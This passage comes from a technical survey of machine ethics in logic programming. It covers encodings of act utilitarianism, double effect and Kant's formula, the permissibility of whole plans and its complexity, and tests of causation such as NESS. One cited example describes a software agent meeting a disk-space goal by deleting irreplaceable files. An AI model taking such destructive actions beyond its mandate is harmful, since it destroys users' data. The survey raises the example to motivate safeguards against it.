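imp(dde, A) :- cons(A, E1), bad(E1), cons(E1, E2), good(E2).
imp(dde, A) :- imp(benCosts, A).

% Whatever is not impermissible is permissible.
per(P, A) :- principle(P), act(A), not imp(P, A).
```

The last rule makes permission the default, so under the closed-world assumption the program permits a drug whose fatal side effect nobody has listed.

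Some principles can rule out every action available to the agent. In the journal version, Berreby and colleagues separate principles that select the best option from those that set a fixed standard. Act utilitarianism and least bad consequence select the best option, so they always permit at least one action. The other four set a standard that every available action could fail. Berreby and colleagues also order some principles by strictness. For example, double effect includes the test of benefits against costs as one of its conditions, so any action it permits also passes that test.

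### The medical dilemma

Berreby and colleagues tested the framework on an invented case. A doctor must choose one of three experimental treatments for a group of 100 patients with a disease that is very hard to live with.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |

Under Gamma, 30 of the 50 cures depend on organs from the 30 patients who die. In the program, those deaths are automatic events that trigger the additional cures.

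First, the doctor values only helpfulness. This value has a weight of 1, and so does every patient. A cure displays helpfulness, a killing displays its opposite, and leaving a patient unchanged does neither. The weight of each treatment is therefore the number of cures minus the number of deaths:

- Alpha: 15 − 20 = −5
- Beta: 30 − 25 = 5
- Gamma: 50 − 30 = 20

Next, they replace helpfulness with a right to life and leave everything else as it was. Only killing negates this right. By the rule for rights, curing a patient is good, but so is leaving a patient unchanged:

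- Alpha: 15 + 65 − 20 = 60
- Beta: 30 + 45 − 25 = 50
- Gamma: 50 + 20 − 30 = 40

The order has reversed. Each patient who survives counts as 1 and each who dies counts as −1, so the total is 100 minus twice the number of deaths, and cures no longer affect it. Act utilitarianism, which permitted only Gamma because it had the most cures net of deaths, now permits only Alpha because it kills the fewest people.

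| Principle | Permits under helpfulness | Permits under the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Least bad consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits against costs | Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Code against killing | None | None |
| Kant's formula | None | None |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Double effect rejects Gamma in both cases because the deaths lead to cures. Alpha's deaths lead to nothing good, so only the condition on proportion can exclude it. Alpha fails that condition with a weight of −5 and passes with a weight of 60. The printed listing misnames the predicate for this condition, but the published verdicts match the doctrine as described. Beta's deaths are a side effect, and its weight is positive under both accounts.

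Berreby and colleagues also include rule utilitarianism, which judges an action by the total effect of the general rule it falls under. They class all three treatments as instances of one rule, "give uncertain cures". Under helpfulness, the rule has a weight of −5 + 5 + 20 = 20, so even Alpha is permissible. The verdict depends on how the programmer groups the actions. In the journal version, Alpha falls under a different rule from the other two treatments and is impermissible.

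### How much depends on the modelling

The right-to-life result arises because the program, oddly, credits a treatment for every patient it doesn't kill. A drug that cured nobody and killed 50 of 100 patients would have a weight of 50 − 50 = 0, so it would pass the test of benefits against harms. It would also pass the double effect test, since no death would lead to anything good.

The doctor also has no option to withhold treatment. If the programmer added that option and recorded all 100 patients as unchanged, the option would have a weight of 100, and act utilitarianism would choose it over Alpha. If the programmer recorded no events for it, its weight would be 0 and it would rank below all three drugs.

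Berreby and colleagues dropped this definition in the journal version. There, an event must restore a condition that a right protects to be good, not merely avoid violating the right. Preventing a bad event also counts in an action's favour. For the medical dilemma, the new definition would give weights of −20, −25 and −30, since none of the treatments brings anyone back to life. Act utilitarianism would still choose Alpha, because the treatments rank in the same order. The principles of benefits against costs and double effect would reject all three, because they depend on whether weights are above or below zero.

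The result also depends on how an outcome is divided into events. In 2017, the deaths under each treatment formed a single event, so Alpha's worst consequence was 20 deaths and Gamma's was 30. The journal version divides the patients into 20 groups of five and gives each group one of six variants of the disease. Each treatment cures some variants and kills patients with others. Total cures and deaths are unchanged, but each fatal event now kills five people. The worst consequences therefore tie, and the principle of least bad consequence permits all three treatments. When Berreby and colleagues add up each treatment's harm before comparing, only Alpha is permitted.

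They also tried adding a second value, respect for the dead, with the same weight as helpfulness. Gamma's six transplants each violate this value for a group of five donors, which reduces Gamma's weight by 30, to −10. Act utilitarianism then chooses Beta, although Beta itself hasn't changed.

The journal version's other test is a trolley problem with two people on the side track instead of one. If prevented deaths count as good, pushing one person off a bridge to stop the trolley has a weight of 5 − 1 = 4, and diverting the trolley has a weight of 5 − 2 = 3. Act utilitarianism permits only the push, while double effect permits only the diversion, even though it kills one more person. The trolley problem was designed to bring out this disagreement, so the result is a reasonable check that the rules express the two principles.

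Sarmiento and colleagues acknowledge that the field has relied mainly on thought experiments with few factors, few possible actions and certain outcomes. Results on such puzzles are not evidence that the framework works elsewhere. SCAI's *Merging action models to non-monotonic and deontic logics* describes Sarmiento's doctoral project, which was meant to test the group's models on real cases from health technology, social robotics and autonomous cars.

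### Does the Kant rule capture Kant?

Under Kant's formula, we must treat people never merely as a means, but always also as ends in themselves. Of the three treatments, only Gamma clearly uses anyone as a means, because it requires the organs of the dead. The patients who die under Alpha or Beta contribute nothing to the cures. Kantians may object to those treatments too, but they would need other grounds.

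The rule rejects all three because it tests only whether some event involves people and is not an aim of the action. It does not test whether that event served as a means. The doctor's aim is to cure, so any death makes a treatment impermissible.

The rule can forbid a treatment even if nobody dies. In the 2017 program, leaving patients unchanged is also an event that involves them, and the doctor doesn't aim at it. A harmless drug that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the hundredth would therefore be impermissible. But the rule doesn't forbid harm that the agent aims at, so a poisoner whose only aim was to kill the victims would satisfy the rule.

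The journal version counts people as involved only if the event is bad for them, which Berreby and colleagues call a first approximation. This restriction deals with the hundredth patient, but the program still rejects all three treatments and permits the poisoning. Bourgne (2023), one of the framework's designers, noted in the talk *Éthique et causalité* that Kant's formula requires further specifying the individuals whom events affect.

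A rule closer to the wording would require the event to contribute to the aim:

```
imp(means, A) :- cons(A, E), effect(E, involves(X)), not aim(A, E),
                 cons(E, G), aim(A, G).
```

In the medical dilemma, this would forbid only Gamma. But it would also forbid a surgeon from asking a nurse for a scalpel, because the nurse's help involves a person, is not the surgeon's aim and leads to the cure. The request is acceptable because the nurse has agreed to help and can refuse, so the surgeon doesn't treat the nurse *merely* as a means. To express that, the program would need facts about consent or some other account of treating a person as an end, and the framework has neither. Berreby and colleagues said in 2017 that their rules were only one of many possible translations of the philosophical principles. The translation of this formula is poor enough that we can learn little about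 Kant from its verdicts.

### From one action to a plan

The rules of the 2017 framework assign the total weight to an action rather than to a simulation, which works only if each simulation contains one action. Berreby and colleagues conceded this restriction.

Suppose a delivery by the medicine robot is worth 10. The delivery depends on both loading the medicine and driving to the ward, so it is a consequence of both actions, and each would receive the full 10. The plan as a whole would have no weight, and adding up the weights of its steps would count the delivery twice.

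The group took up the problem in stages. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) extended the action model so that it can generate plans. The choice rule works like the one in the robot program, except that the solver may pick no action at any given moment. Each answer set then describes one complete course of action. The plans include omissions because an agent can be responsible for failing to act, as when someone watches a child drown. The rest of the paper is about causal relations and adds no new principles of the Right.

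Generating plans this way makes them harder to compare. If each plan has its own answer set, a rule within one answer set cannot refer to the others, so the rules for act utilitarianism cannot compare plans. The French journal version proposes generating a separate record of each course of action, naming each record, and combining them as input for the ethical rules, although each of its examples still judges only one action. This is practical for three treatments, but with three possible actions and the option of doing nothing at each of ten moments, there could be over a million records to combine.

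The group later named the framework ACE, for action, causality and ethics. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) presents ethical principles as methods for assessing plans as well as actions, and allows several agents to act at the same time. The 2022 version by Sarmiento and colleagues takes a set of timed actions as input. Their main contribution is to translate into ASP a more careful definition of causes they had proposed in an earlier paper, and to prove that the program agrees with the definition. Their example is two factories that pollute a lake.

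Bourgne also lists plans among the decisions that ACE should evaluate. But the act-utilitarian rule in the talk scores each action at each time separately, by its consequences, and rejects it if any other action scores higher. Read literally, the rule compares the steps of a single plan with one another. If a robot opened a door and then rescued someone, opening the door could be impermissible because the rescue scored higher.

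## When is a whole plan permissible, and how hard is it to tell?

Evaluating actions one by one made the medicine robot arrive empty, because loading has no benefit until later. It also rules out steps that make things worse at first, such as waking a patient to give a drug. But it can permit a harmful action, such as pushing a crate onto a railway track, because nobody is hurt until the train comes.

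### Don't disturb, and clean up afterwards

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) puts constraints on whole plans. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

Let W₀ be the initial state, Wⱼ the state after step j and Wₙ the final state. Weld and Etzioni define two constraints for a condition C:

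- *dont-disturb*(C): if C holds in W₀, it must hold in every Wⱼ.
- *restore*(C): if C holds in W₀, it must hold in Wₙ, unless the goal requires C to be false.

A *dont-disturb* constraint outranks the goal, so the agent refuses an order it cannot carry out safely, but a *restore* constraint ranks below the goal, so the agent may leave a condition unrestored if it can't achieve the goal otherwise. Both constraints protect only what was true at the start, so the agent doesn't have to fix a private file that everyone can already read. For the same reason, *dont-disturb* constraints can never contradict one another, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all.

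The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. Suppose every file must either exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner is considering an action that deletes `paper.tex`. It has four options:

1. Ignore the threat, if the constraint was already broken for that file at the start.
2. If the action deletes the file only under some condition, make sure that the condition is false.
3. Copy the file to tape first.
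4. Reject the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Each test is fast, since its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni preferred such constraints to a utility function because finding the best plan may require examining every plan.

They assume, however, that the agent is the only cause of change. A runaway trolley breaks this assumption. If the agent does nothing, five people die, and a constraint that protects their lives would treat the agent as if it had killed them. A definition for such cases has to separate what the plan causes from what would have happened anyway.

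### Six principles for plans

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) defines when a plan is permissible in a world that can also change without the agent acting. A journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, appeared in 2020. In their planning language, a fluent can take more than two values, and a *fact* is a fluent with a particular value, such as man = dead. Timed events occur at fixed moments if their preconditions hold.

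A function u assigns a number to every action and every fact, and a negative number means the action or fact is bad. The utility of a state is the sum of u over all its facts. The value of an action isn't part of this sum, so an action can be bad in itself even if all its effects are good.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if |
|---|---|
| Deontological | u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in it |
| Utilitarian | its final state has at least as much utility as any other reachable state |
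| Do-no-harm | every bad fact in its final state would still be there if the agent left out any subset of the plan's actions |
| Asimovian | no alternative plan avoids any of the bad facts in its final state |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | no bad fact in its final state is a means to a goal |

A fact m is a *means* to a goal fact e if the plan achieves e but would not achieve it if m were deleted from the effects of some of the actions.

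Double effect combines several of these principles. The plan must satisfy the deontological principle and do-no-instrumental-harm, and the utility of its final state must be above zero. The definition represents intention by also requiring that at least one goal fact be good and none be bad.

The Asimovian principle is stricter than do-no-harm. A plan with some of its actions left out is itself an alternative plan, so if no alternative avoids a harm, no shortened version does either.

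### The lever and the footbridge

In the lever case, the tram moves at times 1 and 2 whatever the bystander does. It kills five men if the lever points right and one man if the lever points left. The only action, pulling the lever, is neutral. The survival of the five has a value of 5 and their death −5, while the survival of the one man has a value of 1 and his death −1. The goal is for the five to live.

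In the footbridge case, the only action is pushing a big man off the bridge, which has a value of −1. Pushing changes his state from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". At time 1, the tram kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. The values of life and death are the same as before.

Acting gives a utility of 5 − 1 = 4 in either case, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4. These totals apply only after the tram has finished its run. Just before it hits anyone, all six people are alive and the utility is 6.

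| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
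| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Lindner and colleagues state all the verdicts on pulling and pushing. For doing nothing, they state only the utilitarian, do-no-harm and Asimovian verdicts, and the other three follow from the definitions. The Asimovian principle permits none of the options because it checks each harm separately, and the agent can avoid either harm but not both.

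The push is impermissible under double effect, both because pushing is bad in itself and because the man's death is a means to the goal. Later papers, including *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), use such reasons to explain verdicts to users.

The second reason depends on how the model represents the man. "Dead on the track" is a single fact, so deleting it puts him back on the bridge, and the tram kills the five. If the programmer instead used one fluent for his position and another for whether he is alive, deleting only his death would leave him on the track, where his body would still stop the tram. His death would then no longer be a means, and do-no-instrumental-harm would permit the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Someone can always say that they needed only the man's body on the track, not his death.

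The test of proportion has a different weakness, because it counts facts that the plan doesn't affect. In a reversed lever case, pulling the lever saves one person and kills five as a side effect. The final utility is 1 − 5 = −4, so double effect forbids pulling the lever. If the programmer adds a hundred people elsewhere in the city, each alive and worth 1, the total rises to 96 and the same act becomes permissible. Comparing the final state with what would have happened without the plan would avoid this problem.

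### Why the test needs subsets

The do-no-harm principle uses a counterfactual test of whether the harm would still have occurred if the agent had acted differently, although other accounts of causation exist. For a single action, the test is to leave the action out and check whether the harm still occurs. For a plan, there are several possible tests.

Testing a plan by leaving out one action at a time misses some harms. If a robot puts two crates on a railway track and either is enough to derail the train, the train still derails when one crate is left out. Leaving out the whole plan also misses some harms. Lindner and colleagues consider a plan that removes a harm present at the start and later brings it back. The result is no worse than if the agent had done nothing, but the second action does harm, and leaving out that action alone reveals it.

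They make the same point about means with a lamp and a candle. A plan switches on the lamp and lights the candle, so that an object in the room becomes visible. Light in the room is clearly a means to seeing the object. But if we delete "the room is lit" from the effects of only one action, the object is still visible because of the other, so we have to delete it from both.

The definition has to consider every subset of the occurrences, because always deleting all of them doesn't work either. Suppose a plan presses a toggle switch twice, which returns the light to its original state. Deleting both presses leaves the light in that state, but deleting one changes it.

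In a 2018 workshop version, Lindner and colleagues also show why the order of events isn't enough to identify a means. A robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob and then Alice. An earlier definition by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would count Bob's desire for tea as a means to Alice's having tea, because the robot acts on his desire before it serves her. The counterfactual test doesn't count it as a means, because Alice still gets tea when Bob's desire is deleted.

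Deleting an action can leave later ones without their preconditions. Lindner and colleagues skip those later actions and continue with the rest of the plan, so the verdict depends on how the programmer writes the actions. Benninger found this in a student project at Freiburg, described in *Moral Planning* (2018). He built a do-no-harm planner for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto target squares. His version adds a cat, which the player can kill, and a train, which crashes if a crate is on the track.

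In one example, a crate is on the track from the start. The plan is to walk right twice and push a different crate up to its target. If the player leaves out the first move, the same push shifts the crate on the track and prevents the crash. But the planning software had turned "move right" into a separate action for each square. Without the first move, the later actions referred to the wrong squares, so the planner skipped them and treated the crash as unavoidable. Benninger considers this an error and rewrote the actions to fix it.

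The corrected verdict is also strange, because the train would have crashed even if the player had stood still. Under the definition, the plan is impermissible only because part of it, carried out alone, would have accidentally prevented the crash. Do-no-harm was meant to cover what the agent does, not what it fails to prevent, but in this case the definition doesn't clearly separate the two.

### How hard is the check?

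*Complexity classes* group problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains them for readers from philosophy. Four of them matter here:

- **P**: a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³.
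- **NP**: if the answer is yes, there is a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- **co-NP**: if the answer is no, there is such a proof.
- **PSPACE**: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation takes.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. On the standard assumption that P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete, co-NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time. This limit concerns the worst case, and Stenseke notes that such a problem need not cause trouble as long as the inputs stay small.

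| Principle | What the check compares the plan with | Complexity of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Nothing | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | The same plan with some actions left out | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | The same plan with some effects deleted | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same plan with some effects deleted | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | Every reachable state | PSPACE-complete |
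| Asimovian | Every other plan | PSPACE-complete |

For the deontological principle, a program reads through the plan once and looks for a bad action.

Checking whether a plan satisfies do-no-harm is in co-NP because a violation has a short proof, consisting of a harmful fact and a list of actions to leave out. A program can simulate the plan without those actions and check whether the harm is gone. Finding the right list is the difficult part, since a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets.

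To prove that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, Lindner and colleagues translate 3SAT into it. 3SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause of a formula true, where each clause offers three alternatives. They build a plan with these actions, in this order:

1. For each variable vᵢ, an action Vᵢ makes it true. Leaving out Vᵢ keeps it false.
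2. For each clause, an action marks it as satisfied if at least one of its alternatives is true.
3. An action G removes a harm that was present at the start, if every clause is satisfied.
4. An action B brings the harm back.

The full plan ends in harm. To avoid the harm, the agent must leave out B and also choose which of the actions Vᵢ to leave out so that every clause comes out true. This is possible exactly when the formula has a solution, so a program that could check do-no-harm quickly could also solve 3SAT quickly. (The printed proof has two slips. It gives G the wrong effect, and it says that impermissibility is co-NP-hard where it should say permissibility.)

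The proof for do-no-instrumental-harm is much the same, except that it deletes effects instead of actions. Double effect has the same complexity because it includes that principle and its other conditions are easy to check.

The utilitarian principle is harder to check because a plan must be compared with every possible alternative. With n true-or-false fluents there are up to 2ⁿ states, so even the shortest plan that reaches a better state may be too long to write down as a proof. A program can still search for such a plan with limited memory by guessing one action at a time and storing only the current state.

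Lindner and colleagues show that this check is as hard as planning. They add two actions to an arbitrary planning problem. The first is always available and achieves something worth 1. The second becomes available only when the original goal holds, and it achieves something else worth 1. The plan with only the first action has a utility of 1. It is impermissible exactly when the original problem has a solution, because the agent could then reach a utility of 2. Deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so this check is too.

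To test a plan against the Asimovian principle, a program can take each harm in the final state and use a planner to check whether any plan avoids it. Conversely, if a programmer declares an unmet goal to be a harm, then doing nothing is impermissible exactly when some plan achieves that goal.

### What changes in ASP

Lindner and colleagues do not encode their principles in ASP. The conclusions below about encoding and generating plans are inferences from their definitions and from known results about logic programs, and the short programs are sketches.

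An ASP planner searches for plans up to a fixed length, which makes planning easier. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* reports that deciding whether a plan of polynomial length exists is NP-complete. Plain ASP programs, which have choice rules and constraints but no "or" in the heads of their rules, suit this task because they can express the problems in NP.

The limit also lowers the complexity of the utilitarian and Asimovian checks from PSPACE to co-NP, because a rival plan is now short enough to write down as proof that the first plan is impermissible. But the limit weakens the principles, since the best plan with up to ten steps may be worse than one with eleven.

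To check a finished plan against do-no-harm, we can write a program that looks for a counterexample. In the medicine robot's program, these lines replace the choice rule and the goal constraint:

```
{ skip(T) } :- plan(A, T).
occ(A, T)   :- plan(A, T), not skip(T), possible(A, T).
avoided     :- end_harm(F), not holds(F, n).
:- not avoided.
```

The facts `plan(A, T)` list the plan's steps, `n` is the final time, and `end_harm(F)` lists the harms present at the end of the full plan. The solver chooses which steps to skip, and each answer set is a choice that avoids one of those harms. The plan is therefore permissible if there are no answer sets.

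Generating a permissible plan is a separate problem, and its difficulty doesn't follow the order in the table above. For the deontological principle, one hard constraint is enough. For the utilitarian principle, weak constraints can do the comparison:

```
% deontological
:- occ(A, T), bad(A).

% utilitarian, in place of the hard goal constraint
:~ holds(F, n), utility(F, U).  [-U@2, F]
:~ not goal.                    [1@1]
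```

The solver looks for the final state with the greatest utility and, if several tie, chooses one that reaches the goal. If the best answer set doesn't reach the goal, no plan within the length limit both reaches the goal and satisfies the principle. The program must also include a waiting action so that plans shorter than the limit are considered.

Finding a plan that satisfies the Asimovian principle takes several solver runs. Whether some plan avoids a given harm doesn't depend on which plan we are judging, so we can use the solver to check each harm separately. We then forbid all the avoidable harms with hard constraints and search for a plan.

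Do-no-harm has no such shortcut, because it compares each plan with fragments of that plan. Letting the solver choose the plan as well and changing the last line to `:- avoided.` would not turn the counterexample program into a working planner. Each answer set would contain one plan and one choice of steps to skip, and the solver could always choose to skip nothing. The harm would then remain, `avoided` would be false, and every plan would pass.

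We need a plan where the harm remains for *every* choice of steps to skip. Problems of this form, a guess followed by a co-NP check, make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. The 3SAT proof seems to extend to this case if the planner sets some of the variables and the choice of skipped steps sets the others, which would make the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP, as most complexity theorists believe, no plain program of reasonable size can solve it in general. The same would apply to do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect.

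A similar problem is familiar from *conformant* planning, where a robot doesn't know its initial state and needs a plan that reaches the goal from every possible one. *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) notes that finding such a plan of limited length is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and that ASP can express the problem only with sophisticated encodings that are hard to understand.

Those encodings use *saturation*, which requires rules with "or" in their heads. For do-no-harm, the program would guess which steps to skip, and further rules would make all the skip atoms true whenever the harm remained. A stable model must be minimal, so this full set would be stable only if no choice of skipped steps avoided the harm. The rules in this part of the program cannot use default negation on the atoms they fill in. The robot's persistence rule does, so the programmer would have to rewrite it. *How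 to build your own ASP-based system?!* (2020) describes a way to automate some of this work. The programmer writes an ordinary program for the guess and another for the check, and a general encoding combines them.

*Beyond NP* (Amendola, Ricca and Truszczynski, 2019) extends the language instead. In ASP(Q), a programmer can state that there is an answer set of one program such that a condition holds for every answer set of a second program. The first program would generate the plan and the second would choose the steps to skip. *Planning with Incomplete Information in Quantified Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner built on a related language and tests it on conformant problems and on plans that branch on what the agent observes, but not on ethical principles.

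Another option is to generate plans and check them one at a time, as Benninger did with an ordinary search algorithm. For his third puzzle, a standard planner took 0.003 seconds to find a 5-step solution that kills the cat. The permissible solution has 22 steps, and a version of Benninger's planner that checks only plans that reach the goal found it in under a second.

The fourth puzzle is the same except that the train crashes at the first time step, whatever the player does. The solution again has 22 steps, but the same version now took 13 to 14 minutes. The crash is a harm in the final state, so the planner had to try all 2²² = 4,194,304 subsets of the plan to confirm that none prevents it. Three of the five versions that Benninger tested found no solution to this puzzle within an hour. An ASP solver running the counterexample program might be much faster because it wouldn't have to try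 the subsets one by one, but its worst case would be the same.

A programmer who wants to stay with a plain program can forbid all harm in the final state:

```
:- harm(F), holds(F, n).
```

Any plan that satisfies this constraint also satisfies do-no-harm, because it leaves no harm to test. But the constraint is too strict when some harm is unavoidable. It would allow solutions to two of Benninger's four puzzles and rule out every plan for the other two, in which the player cannot prevent the crash.

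## How does a program decide what the agent caused?

Duties and outcome-based rules both depend on what the agent caused. "Do not kill" forbids actions that cause a death, and adding up benefits and harms requires knowing which harms the action caused. Lindner and colleagues test for causation by deleting parts of a plan, but this can fail when someone else would have caused the same harm.

Sarmiento and colleagues describe a common shortcut of comparing the states before and after an action and attributing every difference to the action. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track just before an agent diverts the trolley, the shortcut attributes that death to the agent.

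They use a story about a polluted lake to test accounts of causation. A village gets its water from the lake through a waterworks, which fails if pollution passes a threshold. One factory on the lake makes speakers and another makes life-saving medicine. The plant that treats the medicine factory's waste has broken down, so the waste from either factory is enough to pass the threshold. The first two cases below are theirs, and the third is a variation:

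1. **Together:** both factories start production at the same time.
2. **In turn:** the speaker factory starts first and the medicine factory a few hours later.
3. **Open gate:** only the speaker factory starts. A robot could close a gate before the waste reaches the lake, but it does nothing.

In all three cases, the village loses its water.

### Following chains of effects

The *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a set of rules for working out which fluents hold at each moment from the events that start and end them. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) uses the event calculus to trace what an action leads to. The paper rejects the simpler idea that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In its example, Suzy shatters a bottle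 with a rock while Billy stands by with another. If she had not thrown her rock, Billy would have thrown his and broken the bottle anyway, yet Suzy is clearly responsible for breaking it.

Their program therefore follows only the events that actually occurred. These are the three rules from the 2017 version by Berreby and colleagues, without the argument for simulations:

```
% from an event to its effects
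cons(E, T, F) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, F), holds(F, T+1).

% from a precondition to the event
cons(F, T, E) :- occurs(E, T), prec(F, E), holds(F, T).

% joining the links
cons(E1, T1, E3) :- cons(E1, T1, C), cons(C, T2, E3),
                    event(E1), event(E3), T2 > T1.
```

At the lake, starting production creates waste, the waste triggers a discharge, the discharge takes the lake over the threshold, and the waterworks fails. When both factories start together, a chain runs from each to the failure, so both are causes.

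One gap in the rules is that they don't check whether an effect already held before the event. When the factories start one after another, the lake is already over the pollution threshold when the medicine factory's waste arrives, but the rules still treat the lake's state as a consequence of that discharge. In Sarmiento and colleagues' model, the waterworks fails again at every step while the lake stays polluted, so the medicine factory would count as a cause of the next failure.

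The rules also don't check that a fluent stayed true between the action that caused it and the event that required it. Suppose Ann opens a valve, Bob closes it, and Carol opens it again just before a flood. The open valve is an effect of Ann's action and a precondition of the flood, so Ann counts as a cause of the flood.

The 2015 rules were even looser, because `Consequence` had no time argument. An event that made a fluent true could therefore count as a cause of something that happened earlier, when the fluent held for another reason. Adding the condition `T2 > T1` fixed this.

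### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Sarmiento and colleagues close both gaps by building on the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for injury claims. A condition is a cause of a result if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the result but would not have been enough without that condition. It can therefore be a cause even if the result would have happened anyway.

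To apply the test to an automatic event, they look for what made its trigger true. If the trigger ψ holds at time t, the search goes as follows:

1. Find every set W of fluent values that hold at t and make ψ true, where no smaller part of W would do so.
2. For each value l in W, find the events that last made it true. An event e at time s qualifies if l was false at s, e makes l true, and l holds at every moment after s up to t.
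3. If e was itself an automatic event, repeat the search with e's trigger.
4. Stop at actions that an agent chose and at facts that were true at the start.

The trigger for a discharge into the lake is

speaker waste ∨ (medicine waste ∧ treatment plant broken).

If the factories start together, both sides of this formula are true. Both starts are then causes, and so is the broken treatment plant. If the speaker factory starts first, the lake has already passed the threshold when the medicine factory adds its waste, so only the speaker factory caused the village's loss of water.

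In the notation of the earlier rules, the main change is the last condition here:

```
initiated(E, F, T) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, F), not holds(F, T).
```

Other rules carry a causal link from one moment to the next only while the fluent holds, so Bob breaks the link to Ann when he closes the valve.

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their ASP program is sound and complete, meaning that it derives all the causes that fit the definition and no others. The proof assumes discrete time, actions with only one possible result, and triggers written as a list of alternatives with none redundant. If a trigger had a redundant alternative, as in a ∨ (a ∧ b), the program would report whatever made b true as a cause, even though a alone is enough. The proof doesn't show that the definition matches our judgements about causes, or that a programmer has described the lake correctly.

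The way a scenario is described can change which actions count as causes. In another of their examples, a person is wired into a circuit with three parallel switches. One agent closes a switch, and later another agent closes a second switch while someone turns on the power. Both switches count as causes of the shock, although one agent acted earlier and either switch was enough. The result differs from the lake example because each switch has its own fluent, while the factories share one. Suppose the waterworks draws water only in the evening, after both discharges. The medicine factory would then be a cause of the failure if each factory's pollution had a separate fluent, but not if the lake had a single one.

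Sarmiento and colleagues suggest that people who want to single out the earlier switch are judging responsibility, which Wright treats as a separate step after establishing causation.

### Changing the past

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, evaluate statements about what would have happened. Their method adapts the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three steps. Take the claim that the village would have had water if the speaker factory had not started:

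1. Use abduction to find background assumptions that explain what was observed, such as the broken treatment plant.
2. Keep those assumptions, but update the program so that the speaker factory does not start.
3. Check whether the program still derives that the village has no water.

When both factories start together, the shortage would happen even without the speaker factory, because the medicine factory's waste is enough to cause it. The claim that the speaker factory caused the shortage is therefore false. But if nobody has recorded that the medicine factory was running, the program may attribute the shortage to the speaker factory alone and accept the claim.

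Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) tested the approach on classic moral examples in a prototype called Qualm. To apply the doctrine of double effect, they use counterfactuals to identify which harms are means. A harm is a means if the good would not have come about without it. This improves on their 2007 trolley program, in which the programmer had to state which killings were intentional.

Lawyers call the counterfactual definition of causing the *but-for test*. However, Sarmiento and colleagues point out that it fails for the lake. Whether the factories start together or in turn, the village would still have lost its water if only one of them had started, so neither is a cause under this test.

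### Means and intentions

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a richer logic than ASP, with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. It argues that ordinary logic handles these badly. For example, a detective may know that the knife's owner is the killer without knowing that Moe owns the knife. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, we can replace "the knife's owner" with "Moe" and wrongly conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer.

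Their version of double effect follows Mangan's four conditions. It keeps intention and means separate and defines proportion as a net utility above a set threshold. They leave out a further condition, that the agent would rather not have had to act, because it is hard to compute.

The separate condition on intention catches cases that Berreby and colleagues' rule misses. For example, suppose two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill it, so only the other car complies with double effect. Checking this requires access to the system's intentions, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their method cannot verify a black box.

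The test for means removes every statement in the description that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm. If the good effect then disappears, the harm was a means. The printed formula, however, keeps exactly the statements that are supposed to be removed according to the text. In the trolley simulations, the two people on the main track still survive when the man on the side track is removed, but they die when the man whom the agent pushes is removed. The program therefore permits the switch and forbids the push. Simulating each case took about a second or less.

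Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition far from perfect and note that it becomes unintuitive when the two effects share an object. This is a serious problem in medicine. If a drug makes a patient sick before curing her, removing the patient also removes the cure, so the sickness counts as a means to the cure, which makes the drug impermissible.

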